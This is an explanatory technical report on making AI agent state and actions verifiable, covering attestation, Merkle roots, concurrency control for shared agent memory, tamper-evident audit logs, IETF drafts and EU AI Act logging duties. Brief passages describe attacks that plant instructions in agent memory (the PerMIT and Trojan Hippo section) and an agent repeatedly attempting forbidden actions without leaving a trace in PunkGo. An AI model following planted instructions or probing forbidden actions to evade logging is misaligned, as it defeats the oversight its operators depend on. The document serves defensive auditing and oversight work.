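Remote attestation relies on trust in a chip instead of mathematics. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each processor. When a program starts in a protected area of the chip, the processor hashes the program. An auditor sends a fresh random number, and the processor signs it together with the hash. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with the expected program's hash. The random number stops the company from replaying an old signature. To cover a particular decision, the program can add the hashes of the model, the input and the output to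 what the processor signs.

This takes a tiny fraction of the computation that a zero-knowledge proof needs, and the protected area can also hide the model and the customer's data from the machine's operator. Yao and colleagues mention slower execution because protected areas have limited memory and computing power, while Su and colleagues call the efficiency of protected areas appealing. The difference probably depends on the hardware, since older protected areas were small sections of a general processor, while recent data-centre GPUs have their own protected mode.

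The auditor must trust that the manufacturer guards its keys and built the protected area without flaws. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such areas through side channels, for example by measuring a chip's power consumption. Someone who extracts the signing key can sign any statement, including one about a program that never ran. The company in the purchasing example has the machine in its own building, or rents it, so it has plenty of time to try to extract the key.

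### Correct answers from wrong inputs

Allen and colleagues give the example of a program that fetches a weather report. A trusted computer can show that the report came from a particular website and that the program processed it correctly, but not that the report was accurate.

The same applies to the laptops. Suppose the company commits to everything the planner had in its context at 09:06, including the outdated budget. Two firms could rerun the model and agree on every operator's output, or the company could supply a zero-knowledge proof or a signed statement from the processor. Any of these would show that the model chose the laptops given this text, even though the company couldn't afford them. The checks also wouldn't show the auditor whether the company needed the laptops.

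## Shared memory for AI agents: what a root adds to concurrency control

The laptop order based on an outdated budget is an example of a concurrency problem, in which programs running at the same time interfere with each other's data. Databases have long handled this with transactions, which are groups of reads and writes that take effect together or not at all. The problem is harder with agents because a language model may spend seconds or minutes generating text between reading a value and acting on it. *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (Yu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compares two arrangements. If agents share one pool of memory, they can overwrite each other's data or read outdated values. If each agent has its own memory and synchronizes parts of it, the copies tend to become inconsistent. Most real systems combine the two arrangements.

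### Old values, lost updates and unfinished notes

*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) describes a stale read in a travel-booking system. An agent reads a trip date of 14 June and starts to draft a flight reservation. Meanwhile, the user moves the trip to 21 June using another agent, and the first agent books the flight for the 14th.

In a lost update, two agents read the same record, both change it, and the later write overwrites the earlier one. Khan reproduced this in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, using the project's own regression test, and the application raised no error.

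The third failure is acting on a note before its writer has finished checking it. A support agent might record that order 841 qualifies for a refund, and a teammate might pay the refund before the agent has confirmed that the order qualifies. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that most agent memories are prone to this error because they treat every accepted write as established fact.

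How often agents read stale values depends heavily on the task. In *S-Bus*, Khan (2026) tested a program that sits between agents and their shared memory. Four agents designed a data pipeline together, each writing one part and reading all four. In 40 runs without checks, 590 of 639 writes (92%) came from agents that had read an outdated version of another part. In 40 runs with checks, none of the 638 accepted writes did, but the checks rejected about 15 writes per run, nearly one for every write they accepted.

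The 92% measures exposure to stale values, because all four agents worked in parallel and depended on each other's parts. It doesn't show that 92% of the writes were wrong. In another of Khan's tests, each agent wrote its own part, and a language model judged the final result coherent in all 600 runs, whether the agents had read fresh or stale values.

In a pilot of 300 sessions with GPT-4o, the verified study found that outputs relied on stale values in 1%, 35% and 100% of cases on three workloads. Khan designed the 1% and 100% workloads to produce those extremes, so none of these figures estimates how often deployed systems fail. The study also covered work based on plans that a supervisor later withdrew. Supervisors from three model families withdrew 0%, 15.5% and 44.5% of their plans. An unprotected system kept such work, while Khan's system prevented this in all 120 sessions with a withdrawal.

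The S-Bus paper also credits Cemri and colleagues with finding that consistency errors account for 23–31% of failures in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. This figure is unconfirmed and fits poorly with Khan's other paper, which says that studies classifying agent failures largely leave out concurrency errors because current benchmarks hardly test for them.

### Two agents and a budget of €500

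Suppose the purchasing company adds two agents, A and B, that buy supplies from a shared budget of €500. Both read the budget. A chooses a printer for €400 and writes a new budget of €100. B chooses paper and ink for €300 and writes €200, because it also subtracted from €500. Together they have spent €700, but the memory store shows €200 left.

The memory store can prevent this by requiring each write to name the root of the state it is based on:

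```
A and B read:  budget 500, root R0
A writes:      budget 100, based on R0    current root is R0: accepted, new root R1
B writes:      budget 200, based on R0    current root is R1: refused
B rereads:     budget 100, root R1        B can no longer afford €300
```

This method is called optimistic concurrency control, because the agents work without locking anything and the store checks for conflicts only at the end. The store must compare the roots and write the new value in one uninterrupted step, as witnesses do with checkpoints. The agents must also record a purchase before they place the order. Otherwise, B could order the paper and spend the money before the store refuses its update.

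Like the planner with its laptop request, B could still pass the check by naming R1 while reasoning from the old €500. Khan's S-Bus partly prevents this. Its server records which items and versions it has delivered to each agent, and it refuses an agent's write if any of those items, other than the one being written, has changed since. For the item being written, the server relies on the agent to state which version it started from. B could therefore still overwrite the budget by naming the budget's newest version while reasoning from an older one.

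The company could instead let A lock the budget while it works, making B wait. In the verified study, locking used up to 1.6 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that providers charge for) with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times as many with Claude. Letting agents work from a fixed snapshot and checking for conflicts at the end added about 8% on one workload.

### Collisions over unrelated items

Suppose B only wants to correct a supplier's phone number. The correction is unrelated to A's printer, but A's write has changed the root, so the store refuses B's write too. Updating the snapshot time, item 8 in the purchasing system, also changes the root, so the store would have to leave the snapshot time out of this check.

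These false conflicts quickly become common. If the other agents together make one change every ten seconds on average, at random moments, and B needs 30 seconds to prepare its write, the chance that nothing changes in the meantime is only about 5%. But if B depends on three of a thousand items that change equally often, the chance of a real conflict is below 1%.

A whole-state root in effect makes every agent compete to change a single value. When Khan tested this kind of competition in S-Bus, with 16 agents writing to one shared item, 85.6% of attempts failed. If attempts fail independently, an agent has a 54% chance of succeeding within five attempts and needs 20 for a 95% chance. (Khan's paper gives 47% and 19 attempts, but its formula gives the figures used here.) Real conflicts tend to come in bursts, which worsens these odds, and each retry may require another run of the language model.

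The memory store can avoid most false conflicts by checking only the items an agent read. Suppose A has changed a supplier, changing the root from R0 to R1, and B now asks the tool runner to spend part of the €500. The tool runner holds only R1. The budget's leaf L3 hasn't changed, so the store can send a new inclusion proof for €500 under R1, consisting of L4, N(1,2) and the new N(5,8). The tool runner verifies the proof and accepts the request. If another agent had changed the budget, the store couldn't produce such a proof.

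This requires a reliable list of what the agent read. Khan found that when agents used a shared item, they had fetched it in that same step only 26.1% of the time. Otherwise, they took it from earlier conversation. A list kept for the whole session covered 99.8% of the items agents reported using, but agents often reported items they hadn't used, and Khan puts the true coverage below 70%.

An agent may also rely on something being absent. If A and B both check that nobody has ordered a printer, both may order one. Neither has changed an item that the other read, so a check on individual items accepts both orders. S-Bus permits this error, but a check on the whole-state root would catch it.

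As a compromise, an agent that buys a printer can name N(3,4), the tree node that covers the budget and the list of orders. A new order or a change to the budget alters this node, but a corrected phone number in the supplier list does not.

### When an ordinary database is enough

None of this strictly requires a Merkle tree if all the agents trust one database. The database can give every item a version number, and comparing two numbers takes less work than hashing. Khan ran the same workloads on S-Bus and the databases PostgreSQL and Redis. In a test with 427,308 conflicts, none of the three let a conflicting write corrupt the data. Khan presents S-Bus's advantage as simpler operation for agents, not higher speed.

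MemTX uses transactions to handle unfinished notes. An agent's draft stays hidden from agents that read only committed records until it passes four checks on its evidence, its period of validity, conflicts with existing records, and the status of the records it was based on. While a draft is pending, the system blocks irreversible actions such as refunds. If an agent later withdraws a record, MemTX follows the recorded links to everything based on it. It withdraws dependent beliefs, sets summaries aside for rebuilding, and flags any refund already paid.

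Li and colleagues compared MemTX with eight other methods on 90 cases, 60 with a trap and 30 without. MemTX came first with four of five language models and statistically tied with the best alternative on the fifth, and it was the only method that never led to a harmful action. The team wrote the cases around the six kinds of error that MemTX addresses, so the result supports the mechanism but doesn't measure how common those errors are. The protocol section describes no hashes, and a trusted memory store doesn't need any for this purpose.

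A central service has other problems that a root wouldn't fix either. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of MemClaw, a running commercial memory service. MemClaw correctly traced all 50 chains of derived records back to their writers. But an agent that requested a record by its identifier could read material meant for other agents of the same customer, a gap that the operator closed during the study. The service also rejected some corrections as near-duplicates before its contradiction detector could examine them. Both problems could occur even if every agent held the same valid root.

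Hashes are worth adding when the agents have reason to doubt the store. Suppose the company and a supplier share an order book that the supplier runs. The supplier could show the company's agent a version 17 with a price of €400 and its own agent a version 17 with a price of €450. Both agents would pass a version check, but their roots would differ, and the company could discover this by comparing roots or insisting on a witness.

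S-Bus also relies on agents not to forge requests. Khan plans to have each agent authenticate its requests with a secret it shares with the server. This would protect the server from impostors, but the server could still forge an agent's requests because it holds the same secret. To settle disputes between companies, each agent would need to sign its requests with a private key that the server doesn't have.

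### When both values should stay

Refusing B's write makes sense for a budget, because the agents can spend the same money only once. Observations are different. Suppose one agent finds a delivery date of 25 March in an email and another finds 26 March on the supplier's website. If the store keeps only the latest write, it discards one date simply because it arrived earlier.

*StateFuse* (Li and Luo, 2026) proposes a memory that keeps both. Agents add claims and retractions but never delete anything, and two copies of the memory merge by combining all their records. If an item should have one value but has two, every agent that reads it sees the conflict. An agent can choose a date for its own task or decline to choose, but neither changes the shared records. To correct an error, an agent can retract one particular record or retract a claim by its content. Retracting by content also suppresses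 the same claim if it arrives later from another copy.

Keeping conflicting values did not make answers more accurate in the main test. On 282 questions with conflicting information, StateFuse scored 97.5%, and so did a simpler multi-value store, a raw log and a store that keeps only the latest value, because the latest fact was often the correct answer. But StateFuse and the simpler multi-value store showed the agent every contradiction, while the other two showed none. In a separate simulated task where agents could verify doubtful claims, all the methods that preserved conflicting values did equally well, and the latest-value store did clearly worse. The benefit therefore seems to come from keeping the conflict visible, which a team can do without adopting StateFuse.

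A root can cover such a memory. Two copies with the same records, sorted by identifier, would have the same root even if nobody had settled the delivery date. An auditor could later confirm that both dates were on record when an agent chose one.

### Designs that commit to agent state

*On Immutable Memory Systems for Artificial Agents* (Wright, 2025) describes a Merkle Automaton, which hashes the old state, input, new state and time of every step an agent takes. The agent's outputs become leaves of a Merkle tree, and a blockchain transaction stores the root. The system commits facts in memory, along with their sources, in a similar way.

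Wright claims that the resulting agents "cannot hallucinate, cannot fabricate, and cannot revise history". The claim about history is reasonable for anything already on the blockchain. The other two depend on a rule that agents may only state what follows logically from committed facts. If somebody commits a false price, the agent can derive a wrong conclusion from it and supply a valid proof. The rule also excludes language models as the basis of reasoning, so the company would have to replace its planner. Wright defines the design in detail but doesn't report a working version or an experiment. The design stores a plain hash of each fact next to the encrypted copy, so someone could discover a short fact, such as a budget, by hashing guesses until one matches.

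*Composable Attestation* (Sun and Evans, 2026) is about the system's configuration. It combines evidence about the execution environment, hardware, model weights and software libraries into one root. Sun and Evans argue that the same components should give the same result regardless of order, and that an operator should be able to add a component without checking all the others again. They report no implementation or measurements.

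The tree algorithm also repeats the last hash on levels with an odd number of nodes and omits the prefixes that distinguish leaves from inner nodes. Certificate logs avoid both errors. The algorithm sorts components by hash so that their input order doesn't matter, but a new component may then fall in the middle and require recomputing much of the tree. A keyed tree with leaf prefixes would solve these problems.

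*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) protects memory from planted instructions. Text from web pages, files and tools goes into an untrusted part of the memory, and the main agent sees only labels for it. A second model, which can't use tools, searches this part. Before a value from it can reach a sensitive tool, a person or a checking model must confirm that exact value for that tool. For shared memories, the system signs and logs each confirmation. The protection comes from confirming exact values, not from a root over the whole memory.

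Jiang and colleagues prove that, from any valid starting state, every value that reaches a sensitive tool is one the user typed or confirmed for that tool. They also prove that hidden untrusted text can influence the agent only through what appears at the confirmation step. Lean 4, a proof checker, verified both theorems for a single user. The theorems assume that the display is accurate and that whoever confirms a value is trustworthy.

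In tests with Trojan Hippo, a set of attacks that plant instructions in memory for a later session, no attack succeeded when the agent or a small model checked the values. In another test, up to 90 agents built shared knowledge bases without promoting any of the directly planted instructions to trusted status. New agents with access to this knowledge did better on telecom customer-service tasks.

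A PerMIT confirmation has no expiry date and isn't tied to a task. If a manager confirms €400 for the payment tool, the agent can use that amount again for another order without asking, although an unconfirmed payee would still need approval. The company could tie each confirmation to the root of the relevant orders, but the agent would then have to ask the manager again whenever those orders change.

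### What "full state" can include

The eight items in the purchasing system leave out much of what determines an agent's behaviour. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts permissions, login credentials, unfinished commitments and the conditions that wake an agent as part of its lasting state. If the tool runner's login to a supplier expires, the root over the eight items stays the same, but the next order fails. The root also doesn't cover a standing instruction to buy paper every Monday. The company can add these to the tree, as long as it hashes credentials together with random bytes.

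How much of the model itself the company can include depends on who runs it:

| Part | Model on the company's own machines | Model hosted by a provider |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | the files themselves | the name or version the provider reports |
| Instructions | the whole prompt | the company's own prompt, without anything the provider adds |
| Settings | all settings, the random seed and the serving software | the settings the company sends |
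| Memory | all records | records the company keeps, but not the provider's caches |

Item 1 of the purchasing system contains only the label "model version 12". With a hosted model, the provider could replace the weights with a compressed copy under the same name, and the root wouldn't change. The company could send the same test questions every day, and a change in the answers might reveal a new model, but similar answers wouldn't prove that the weights are the same. For that, the provider would have to commit to the weights and prove which ones it used, for example through remote attestation.

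Tools raise the same difficulty. The company can hash the code of a currency converter it runs itself, but if the converter is an online service, it can hash only the service's description and replies. Similarly, when the company orders from a supplier, it can commit to its own record of the order but not to the supplier's database.

### The same root, read differently

Even if the company puts all of this under one root and A and B both hold that root, they could still disagree about what the €500 budget means. If A reads it as including sales tax and B as excluding it, they will set different limits on the same purchase. Comparing roots would not reveal the disagreement, because the hash of "500" is the same under both readings. A different prompt, a different model version or an ambiguous sentence in the policy could cause it.

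Khan tested several agents writing to one shared item. A language model judged the results and found contradictions in all of those produced with conflict checks, compared with 85.6% of those produced without the checks. The checks preserved every agent's contribution, including the incompatible ones, whereas agents working without checks overwrote some of each other's text.

The company can leave less room for interpretation by naming the item "remaining budget in euros, including tax" and letting the tool runner apply the limit with ordinary code. This works well for amounts and dates, but less well for an instruction such as "prefer reliable suppliers", where even two copies of the same model may choose different firms.

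## Audit trails of AI decisions: design, cost and legal duties

If two agents told to "prefer reliable suppliers" choose different firms, an auditor will want to know what each agent had read, which rules the monitor applied, and whether a manager approved. The eight items in the purchasing system cover only the manager's approvals. Companies log what their agents do, but mostly for their own engineers, who can edit the files. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a log for disputes in which the company itself may be a party.

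### One order in eight fields

The recorder intercepts every tool call an agent makes and records each one as an event with eight fields. The last column shows example values for the laptop order at 09:06.

| Field | Content | Laptop order |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | the tool and arguments the model proposed | order laptops, €8,000 |
| Policy evaluation | the rules applied, their verdict, the policy version | spending limit: allowed, version 6 |
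| Human approval | who approved, when, and what they saw | none |
| Execution | the exact call that went out | the message to the supplier |
| Effects | the reply, changes or errors | supplier confirms order 35 |
| Context | sources the agent used, with their hashes, and the environment | budget of €10,000, read at 09:00 |
| Code | hashes of the agent program and its tools | hashes of the planner and the order tool |
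| Delegation | which agent asked, and with what authority | the planner asked the tool runner |

An auditor could find the mistake in this event within minutes. The monitor applied policy version 6 when version 7 was in force, and the planner's budget was six minutes old.

Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of the log. It varies between providers and versions, it may reveal private or commercially sensitive information, and some providers' contracts may forbid logging it. The auditor can therefore see what the planner had read and what it proposed, but has to guess why it chose one supplier over another.

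The approval field needs more than a line of text, because the agent's own software may have written that line. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's log records that somebody confirmed it in the chat window under an employee's account. But the firm's policy requires a permission issued by its authorization server for that recipient and attachment. The server has none, so the email breaks the policy. Bindschaedler and colleagues likewise recommend a signature that ties the approver to the specific action. For the laptops, the signature would have to cover the supplier, the goods and the price.

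Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes having a separate authority sign each precondition of a risky action. For a laptop order, the accounts department might sign that the budget covers it, and the approval system might sign that a manager agreed. Each signature includes an expiry time and a random number specific to that order, so the planner can't reuse it for another. The signatures show who vouched for each fact, but the accounts department can still sign a wrong figure.

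### From an event to an anchored root

The recorder encrypts the eight fields, called the payload, and stores them outside the log. The log itself holds a short record for each event, with its number, its time, the name of the tool, a hash of the payload, and a hash of the previous record. The recorder uses the deterministic form of CBOR for the encoding. After every 100 events it builds a Merkle tree over the batch and links the new root to the one before:

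```
chain:        prev(i) = H(record(i−1))
batch root:   M(t)    = Merkle root over the records in batch t
linked root:  R(t)    = H(M(t) ‖ R(t−1))
first batch:  R(0)    = H(M(0) ‖ 32 zero bytes)
```

It then sends R(t) and a hash of R(t−1) to a program of about 30 lines on a public blockchain, which stores them with the batch number, the sender's address and the time. If the company later deletes a whole batch, the hash sent with the next root no longer matches the root that now comes before it.

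Suppose the laptop order is event 37 of batch 12. The company gives the auditor the record, a proof of seven hashes, and R(11), and the auditor proceeds as follows:

1. Hash the record and combine it with the seven hashes to get M(12).
2. Hash M(12) together with R(11) to get R(12).
3. Compare R(12) with the value on the blockchain, and check that its pointer matches the root anchored for batch 11.
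4. If the company discloses the payload's key, decrypt the payload, hash it, and compare the result with the hash in the record.

The proof and R(11) take up 256 bytes. After the first three steps the auditor knows that the record is genuine, but has seen only its metadata, such as the tool's name and the time.

When the number of events is not a power of two, the program fills the tree by repeating the last leaf. This practice once caused a vulnerability in Bitcoin, because batches of different lengths can produce the same root. A verifier should therefore also check the event numbers and the size of each batch.

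### Costs and detection rates

Bindschaedler and colleagues compared five versions of the recorder, each with one more layer than the last. They measured time and storage on runs of 10,000 synthetic events and tampered with a log of the same length at ten positions.

| Version | Median time per event | 99th percentile | Bytes per event | Edits and deletions found | Forks found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
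| Plain JSON log | 20.3 µs | 30.7 µs | 272 | 0% | 0% |
| + eight fields in CBOR | 6.0 µs | 10.0 µs | 476 | 0% | 0% |
| + hash chain | 48.2 µs | 76.8 µs | 477 | 90% | 0% |
| + batch roots | 48.8 µs | 4.1 ms | 512 | 100% | 0% |
| + anchoring | 47.6 µs | 30.0 ms | 512 | 100% | 100% |

The full system takes 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. The paper's abstract presents these totals as what the system adds, but the table shows that it adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes to the plain log. A hundred thousand events take up 51 megabytes instead of 27. But every hundredth event takes around 30 milliseconds because the recorder also signs a blockchain transaction, which it could do in the background. The planner's language model needs seconds for a decision, so nobody would notice the added time.

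The chain caught 90% of edits and deletions because it missed only changes to the last event, which was one of the ten positions tested and has no later event to expose them. The 100% is weaker evidence than it looks, since the chain could catch the other changes only because the simulated attacker did not recompute the later hashes. A company that writes its own log can recompute all of them, and the batch roots too, so only the version with anchoring protects against the company itself. To test that version, the team recorded a second history on another recorder and compared its roots with the anchored ones. The roots differed at all ten fork positions.

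The test on real data used only 38 events, from five runs of the coding agent SWE-agent, and the full system added about 14 microseconds to each. The events were shell commands, file edits and file reads, with no approvals or delegations. The recorder has therefore handled approvals and delegations only in synthetic data, although disputes will often depend on them.

The team also planted failures in the logs and searched for their causes. Text searches of the plain log returned 79 matches for policy checks and 13 for delegated actions, with only one relevant match in each case. Searching by field returned only the right event both times. The version with the eight fields but no hash chain did just as well, so a company could get this benefit from an ordinary database with the same fields. The team wrote both the failures and the queries, and real investigators might not know what to search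 for.

To estimate the cost of anchoring, the team sent 100 transactions on a test network and measured an average of 91,800 units of gas per transaction. Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum and $2.30 on a second-layer chain, which processes transactions itself and posts summaries to Ethereum. The costs differ only because the team assumed fees 3,000 times higher on Ethereum. The second-layer estimate leaves out the additional fee these chains usually charge for publishing data on Ethereum.

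These figures assume one event per second, so that a batch closes every 100 seconds. If the purchasing agents produce 500 events a day, a batch takes almost five hours to fill, and until it closes the company can rewrite the events in it without detection. The company should instead anchor at fixed time intervals. Anchoring every five minutes would cost about 66 cents a day on the second-layer chain under the same assumptions, and almost $2,000 a day on Ethereum.

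### Choosing an anchor

The more expensive anchors mainly change whom the auditor has to trust. The table follows the comparison by Bindschaedler and colleagues, except that it adds witnesses for the transparency log and lists the recorder's address instead of "none" for the public blockchain.

| Anchor | The auditor must trust | The parties must agree on | Cost per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | the company | nothing | none |
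| Signed digest | whoever holds the signing key | the signer's key | negligible |
| Time-stamping service | the service | which service to use | low |
| Transparency log | the log's operator, or enough of its witnesses | which log to use | low |
| Public blockchain | the chain to keep running and not reverse old blocks | the recorder's address | medium |

A signed digest works if the company sends it to the auditor straight away, but a company that keeps the digest to itself can sign a different one later. A time-stamping service prevents back-dating, but it signs any hash it receives, so the company could have two versions of the same day's records stamped in advance and later show whichever suits it. A transparency log or a blockchain makes this harder, because both versions would be public under the company's name. In the Agent Flight Recorder, if the same sender anchors two roots for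 one batch, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct.

The main argument for a public chain is that it needs no intermediary. Suppose the company's agent passes a task to a supplier's agent, something goes wrong, and the two firms never agreed on a neutral party to keep their records. A third party who receives the payload and the proof can check them against the root on the chain without trusting either firm. The root stays there even if one of the firms goes bankrupt.

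However, the third party has to know which address belongs to the company's recorder. Bindschaedler and colleagues have the operator publish it, for instance in a signed document. A dishonest company could still give the auditor one address and the supplier another, and each would see a consistent history. The parties can prevent this by writing the address into their contract, but if they can agree on an address, they can probably agree on a time-stamping service too.

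The chain also doesn't store payloads or proofs. If the company loses them or refuses to hand them over, the auditor has only a 32-byte number. Many second-layer chains depend on a single computer, the sequencer, to order transactions. If it fails or rejects a transaction, the recorder can send the transaction through Ethereum instead. The agents keep working in the meantime, but their events remain unanchored for longer. An operator can also delay anchoring on purpose, so someone has to check that the roots arrive on time.

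Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and think a log or a time-stamping service may be better between established partners. They didn't test these alternatives against the blockchain. The purchasing company knew its auditor from the start, so it could send each root to the auditor every few minutes. A public chain makes more sense for agents that deal with strangers.

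### Recorders for other settings

Zhang (2026) argues in *Right to History* that people who run agents on their own computers, where no provider keeps a log, have a right to a complete, verifiable record of what the agents did. Zhang built a program called PunkGo to keep this record. Agents submit their actions to PunkGo, which checks permissions and a resource budget and adds the accepted actions to a Merkle tree like those of the certificate logs. PunkGo can also hold an action until a person approves it.

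PunkGo's median time to record an action was between 0.7 and 1.3 milliseconds. With 10,000 entries, an inclusion proof was 448 bytes long but took 19 milliseconds to produce, because the program loads every hash first. A test with 100,000 entries was impractical for the same reason. PunkGo doesn't log actions it refuses, so an agent can keep attempting forbidden actions without leaving a trace. Zhang relies on the resource budget to limit such probing and treats logging refusals as an optional extension.

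Anyone with full control of the machine can stop PunkGo, change the stored events and rebuild the tree. On a personal computer, that is usually the owner. The owner can therefore use the log to see what the agents did, but without an outside anchor, no one else can verify that the owner hasn't altered it.

Brian Kuan wrote *halo-record* for companies that sell AI agents and must answer their customers' security questions. This small Python package adds one line to a hash chain for every action, and the customer can verify the chain without a key. Kuan warns in the documentation that an operator can delete the records of a bad day and reseal the chain. An outside witness who stores only the number of records and the latest hash can expose this. The package replaces raw arguments with hashes and redacted summaries. According to Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, the redaction looks for common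 patterns of secrets and personal data, so an unusual customer number might not be redacted. Kuan described the users so far as mostly engineers and security researchers trying it out.

TRACE adds remote attestation to the audit trail. OPAQUE, which sells technology for protected processors, developed this open specification with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. On 25 August 2026 the Linux Foundation announced that it would govern the specification. According to Infosecurity Magazine, a TRACE record links evidence from the hardware to the software, policies, types of data and tools that an agent used. In the purchasing system, such a record could show that the monitor was running with policy version 6, and the auditor would have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the company. The reference library had almost 135,000 downloads in its first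 ten weeks, but automated build systems often download the same package repeatedly, so the number of users may be far smaller.

*MEMMARK* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to mark an agent's memory so that it can be checked even if all the logs are gone and only a copy of the memory remains. When an agent stores a fact, it often has several equally good options, such as "likes oat milk" and "prefers oat milk", or two older notes to which it could link the new one. MemMark prompts the model for several options with a probability for each, and a secret key determines which one the agent stores. Over many writes, the options still occur with the probabilities the model gave. Someone who holds the key can later repeat the selection and check whether the stored choices match.

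MemMark also hashes each choice, builds a Merkle tree for each session, and signs the root. In tests with two memory systems and three language models, Zhang and colleagues recovered the full 40-bit mark from the final memory alone. The average score on questions about the stored conversations barely changed, from 0.2816 to 0.2804. The recovery uses extra data that MemMark stores next to each memory record, so an attacker can remove the evidence by deleting this data. The mark identifies only the system that wrote the memory, so a memory containing a false supplier address can also carry it.

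### Drafts on agent records

None of these formats is an established standard. Much of the work towards one happens at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Anyone can submit an individual draft there, and it expires after six months unless someone renews or replaces it. The IETF draft *Agent Action Receipts* (2026) refers to at least seven other individual drafts on records of what agents do.

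AIMS, the AI Identity Management System, began as a personal draft that combined existing standards for identity and authorization, according to IDPro's *Assembly Required*. A working group has since adopted it, which is a further step towards a standard. The group's first version, from September 2026, requires audit records to be tamper-evident. Zhao points out that this requirement applies only to software that follows the draft and creates no legal duty. The draft also requires seven fields in every audit record, including the requested action but not its details. A record could therefore comply by stating that the tool runner placed an order, without giving the supplier or the price.

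Several individual drafts build on SCITT, an IETF architecture that is also still a draft. In SCITT, a company signs a statement and submits it to a separate service, which adds it to an append-only log and returns a receipt. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) applies this to agents. The operator signs one record for every payment, contract or other action with outside consequences. A custodian with no stake in the agent's behaviour keeps the log and checks that each record continues the hash chain before accepting it. The record can include a hash of the model's reasoning, which the Agent Flight Recorder leaves out. If the operator keeps the reasoning text, it can later show that the text hasn't changed. The April version of the draft expires on 15 October 2026.

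*Agent Auditing Architecture* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) combines SCITT with remote attestation and records how an agent's permissions change over time. It is an individual IETF draft that expires on 19 November. In another individual IETF draft, outside witnesses check and countersign the log's roots, so nobody needs to trust the service that keeps the log.

The quality of these drafts varies, and a hash chain alone doesn't show that a format is sound. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026) states that a change to any field of a record is detectable, but its hash formula covers only the record's number, session, type of action, tool name, cost, time and previous hash. Because the formula leaves out the inputs and outputs, an operator could change an order for laptops into an order for chairs, or replace the supplier's reply, and the log would still pass every check. This formula is from the first version,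 dated March 2026. The second version, also in the IETF's archive, may hash these fields, which is worth checking before using the format.

### What the AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes three duties to log what high-risk AI systems do. A provider develops such a system or has it developed under its own name, and a deployer uses it.

| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | provider | build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
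| 19 | provider | keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26(6) | deployer | keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

The retention period for deployers must be "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system and at least six months, according to the wording quoted by Flux Point Studios, a vendor of anchoring technology. Under both retention rules, other laws, particularly data-protection law, can set a different period.

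Article 12 doesn't require hashes, signatures, a blockchain or any other cryptographic method. A plain database log could probably satisfy it, although an auditor couldn't tell whether the company had edited the log. Zhao notes that the article also doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, such as that a person approves every external email.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in July 2026 the EU postponed them with an amendment, Regulation 2026/1744. An IETF draft on agent audit trails from August 2026 still gives the original date. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products of Annex I, such as medical devices. An agent that buys office chairs probably falls into neither group. If the company used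 the same kind of agent to rank job applicants, it would need to meet the duties by December 2027.

Two standards should give companies more detail. ISO/IEC 24970, on logging by AI systems, reached the final draft stage at the end of August 2026, and the European standard prEN 18229-1 was still awaiting approval in September. According to VDE, a German association for electrical engineering, the ISO standard covers logging during routine operation, during automated monitoring, and when people intervene.

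Customers and insurers may ask for tamper-evident logs before the law requires them. Kuan told Help Net Security that AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, now requires tamper-evident logging at runtime. He has a financial interest in this, since he plans to fund halo-record by selling a witness service. His own documentation describes the standard more loosely as calling for "continuous runtime evidence", which a log without hashes might also provide. A company that wants to comply with AIUC-1 should read the exact requirement before choosing a recorder.

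### Hashes that anyone can guess

A log of decisions about job applicants contains personal data, and the company may want to prove that the log is unchanged without showing it to everyone. Storing only hashes doesn't keep short values private, because anyone who sees a hash can hash possible values until one matches. A decision that is either "approved" or "refused" takes at most two tries. The date of birth of anyone under a hundred takes at most about 36,500, which a laptop can do in well under a second.

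The remedy is again to add random bytes, called a salt, before hashing:

```
without salt:  SHA-256("refused")        two values to try
with salt:     SHA-256(r ‖ "refused")    r = 32 fresh random bytes
```

The company keeps r with the decision and reveals both to an auditor entitled to see them. Nobody else can test a guess about the decision without r. The recorder must choose a new r for every record. If it reused r, all refusals would have the same hash, and a reader who learned the outcome of one application could identify every other application with the same outcome.

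Emirdag's draft has this weakness. When a company removes a sensitive value from a record, a redaction receipt keeps the value's SHA-256 hash, and the receipt format has no field for a salt. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't describe a salt either. Their payloads are longer and harder to guess, but a supplier that knows everything about an order except which of five managers approved it could identify the manager in at most five guesses. Adding a random value to each payload would solve the problem.

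### Keys for single events, and erasure

An auditor who investigates three events out of a thousand should be able to read only those three. The Agent Flight Recorder therefore encrypts each payload with its own key. It derives the keys with HKDF, a standard function that produces new keys from an old one and can't be run backwards:

```
key for a batch:   K(t)    = HKDF(master secret, batch t)
key for an event:  k(t,i)  = HKDF(K(t), event i)
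```

For the laptop order, the company hands over k(12,37). The auditor can use it to decrypt the order's payload but can't work out the key for event 38. But if a court compels the company to hand over K(12), whoever receives it can read all 100 events in the batch. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that their method limits disclosure only when the company may choose which keys to reveal.

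Encryption can also be used to erase data from a log that nobody can edit. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, people can in many cases demand that a company erase their data. Deleting the encrypted payload may leave copies in backups, but destroying every copy of the key makes them all unreadable. The payload's hash stays in the log, so all the proofs still work.

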